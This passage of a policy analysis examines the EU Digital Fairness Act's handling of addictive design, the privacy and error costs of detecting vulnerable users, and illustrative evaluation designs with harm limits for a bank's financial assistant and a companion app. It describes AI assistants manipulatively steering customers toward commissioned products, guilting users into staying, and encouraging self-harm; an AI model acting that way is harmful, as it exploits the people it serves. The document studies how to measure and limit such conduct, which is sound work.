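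Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) reports in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission considered a measure of this kind, which would have switched off features that keep people online, such as autoplay, by default for all users. The Commission rejected it partly because of concerns about disrupting business models and consumers' experience, and the proposal mostly requires an off switch instead. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. That figure leaves out everyone who opposed action, so it is weak evidence of what the public wants. Still, an off switch is a weak safeguard for people who have trouble stopping, because they have to decide to use it.

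Detecting vulnerable users reduces their privacy. CCIA takes the Digital Fairness Act's wider definition of vulnerability to include addiction and financial distress, and Peters reports its concern that the definition could force companies to monitor users and process sensitive data. The concern is reasonable, but the duty to foresee harm applies to groups. A lender can know that some of its borrowers are in distress without knowing which, and can design its sales messages accordingly.

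Detecting users' vulnerabilities can also help people who want to exploit them. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a two-page checklist, says that companies trade profiles with labels such as "eating disorder" and "fragile senior", which they can use to target people's weaknesses. A chatbot might store such a label to protect someone, but a salesman could use it equally well to target them.

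Detectors also make errors. Suppose 1% of a million users are in a crisis, and a detector correctly flags 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 9,000 people in crisis and 49,500 who are not, so only about 15% of its flags are correct, and it misses 1,000 people in crisis. The false alarms do little damage if a flag only leads the chatbot to mention a helpline, but a great deal if it stops people from moving their own money.

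These drawbacks suggest using detection for only some protections. Developers could remove behaviour that benefits no user, such as invented deadlines, for everyone without any detection. They could use detection to offer extra help, relying on what the user has said in the current conversation and storing no label. Detection would still miss people who hide their distress, so the chatbot's default behaviour has to be safe for them too.

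### A general financial assistant

The two cases that follow are illustrations. Their limits are not an established standard, and another evaluator could reasonably choose different ones.

Suppose a bank's app has an assistant that answers questions about budgeting, loans and investments, and the bank earns a commission on some of the products. A decision counts as bad if independent advisers who know the customer's situation would have advised against it. The control group sees a plain table comparing the same products. If the control group instead used the same assistant without its sales instructions, the comparison would miss any manipulation the assistant does unprompted.

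| Possible loss | Whom to test | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Minor: up to a week's income | A cross-section of customers | 5 extra bad decisions per 100 people |
| Serious: up to three months' income | People looking for a loan, people in debt and people over 75, each as a separate group | 2 extra bad decisions per 100 people in each group |
| Severe: more than three months' income, or a home or pension | Simulated customers, including bereaved and confused ones | No manipulative steering towards such a loss in 3,000 conversations per profile |

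The volunteers in the second row would risk only small sums. Their decisions would show how much the assistant influences them, and raters would judge what the same decisions would cost someone in each group.

The assistant passes the first two rows only if the whole margin of error is below the limit. If 10% of people make a bad decision in the control condition and the assistant has no effect, showing this takes about 1,130 people per group for the first row and 7,100 for the second. Three months' income is 13 times a week's income, so if the limits were scaled to the loss, the second would be about 0.4 extra bad decisions per 100 people, and confirming it would take about 177,000 people per group. The limit of 2 is a compromise between scaling to the loss and what a study can measure.

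The third row counts the assistant's conduct because it would be unethical to let volunteers lose their pensions. If 3,000 conversations pass without an incident, the true rate in conversations of that kind is probably below 0.1%. That could still mean up to 1,000 incidents in a million such conversations, so the bank would also need to monitor the assistant after release.

The bank's report should disclose which products earn a commission, who defined a bad decision, and when the evaluators set the limits. It should give each group's result with its margin of error and identify the groups that could not take part, such as customers with dementia. For the cross-section, it should state the smallest share α at which the assistant stays within the limit of 5.

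### A companion app

An app that acts as a friend or partner needs different measurements, because most of the possible harm builds up over weeks. Suppose the app charges a monthly fee and its terms allow only adults.

| Possible harm | Whom to test | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Minor: staying in a chat after wanting to leave | A cross-section of users | 5 extra people per 100 |
| Serious: seeing friends and family less, or spending more than they can afford | The heaviest 5% of users, and people who live alone, each as a separate group | 3 extra people per 100 in each group after four weeks |
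| Severe: self-harm, or acting on a delusion | Simulated adults in crisis and simulated teenagers | No encouragement in 3,000 long conversations per profile |

The test includes simulated teenagers because some real teenagers will lie about their age. Evaluators should identify the heaviest users by their usage in the month before the trial, since the app may affect how much people use it during the trial.

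For the first two rows, evaluators could randomly assign volunteers to the normal app or to a version without the suspected features, such as messages that ask the user to stay. Each group in the second row would need about 3,100 people if 10% of those using the altered version still came to harm. This comparison can't show whether having a companion app makes people more isolated. To test that, evaluators would need a third group without the app. They should recruit new users, because taking a companion away from someone who depends on it could cause distress.

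The app should not use guilt to keep people from leaving, whether or not this works, because no user benefits from it. This rule would need no reference population. Attachment does not count as a harm in the table, although some people would say it should. A widower may be fond of the app and still see his friends as often as before.

The developer should report results per user as well as per message. It should also report how many people dropped out of the trial, and from which version, since those doing worst may have left first. It should publish the conduct results separately for each simulated profile and disclose whether the evaluators had to stop the trial early for anyone's safety.
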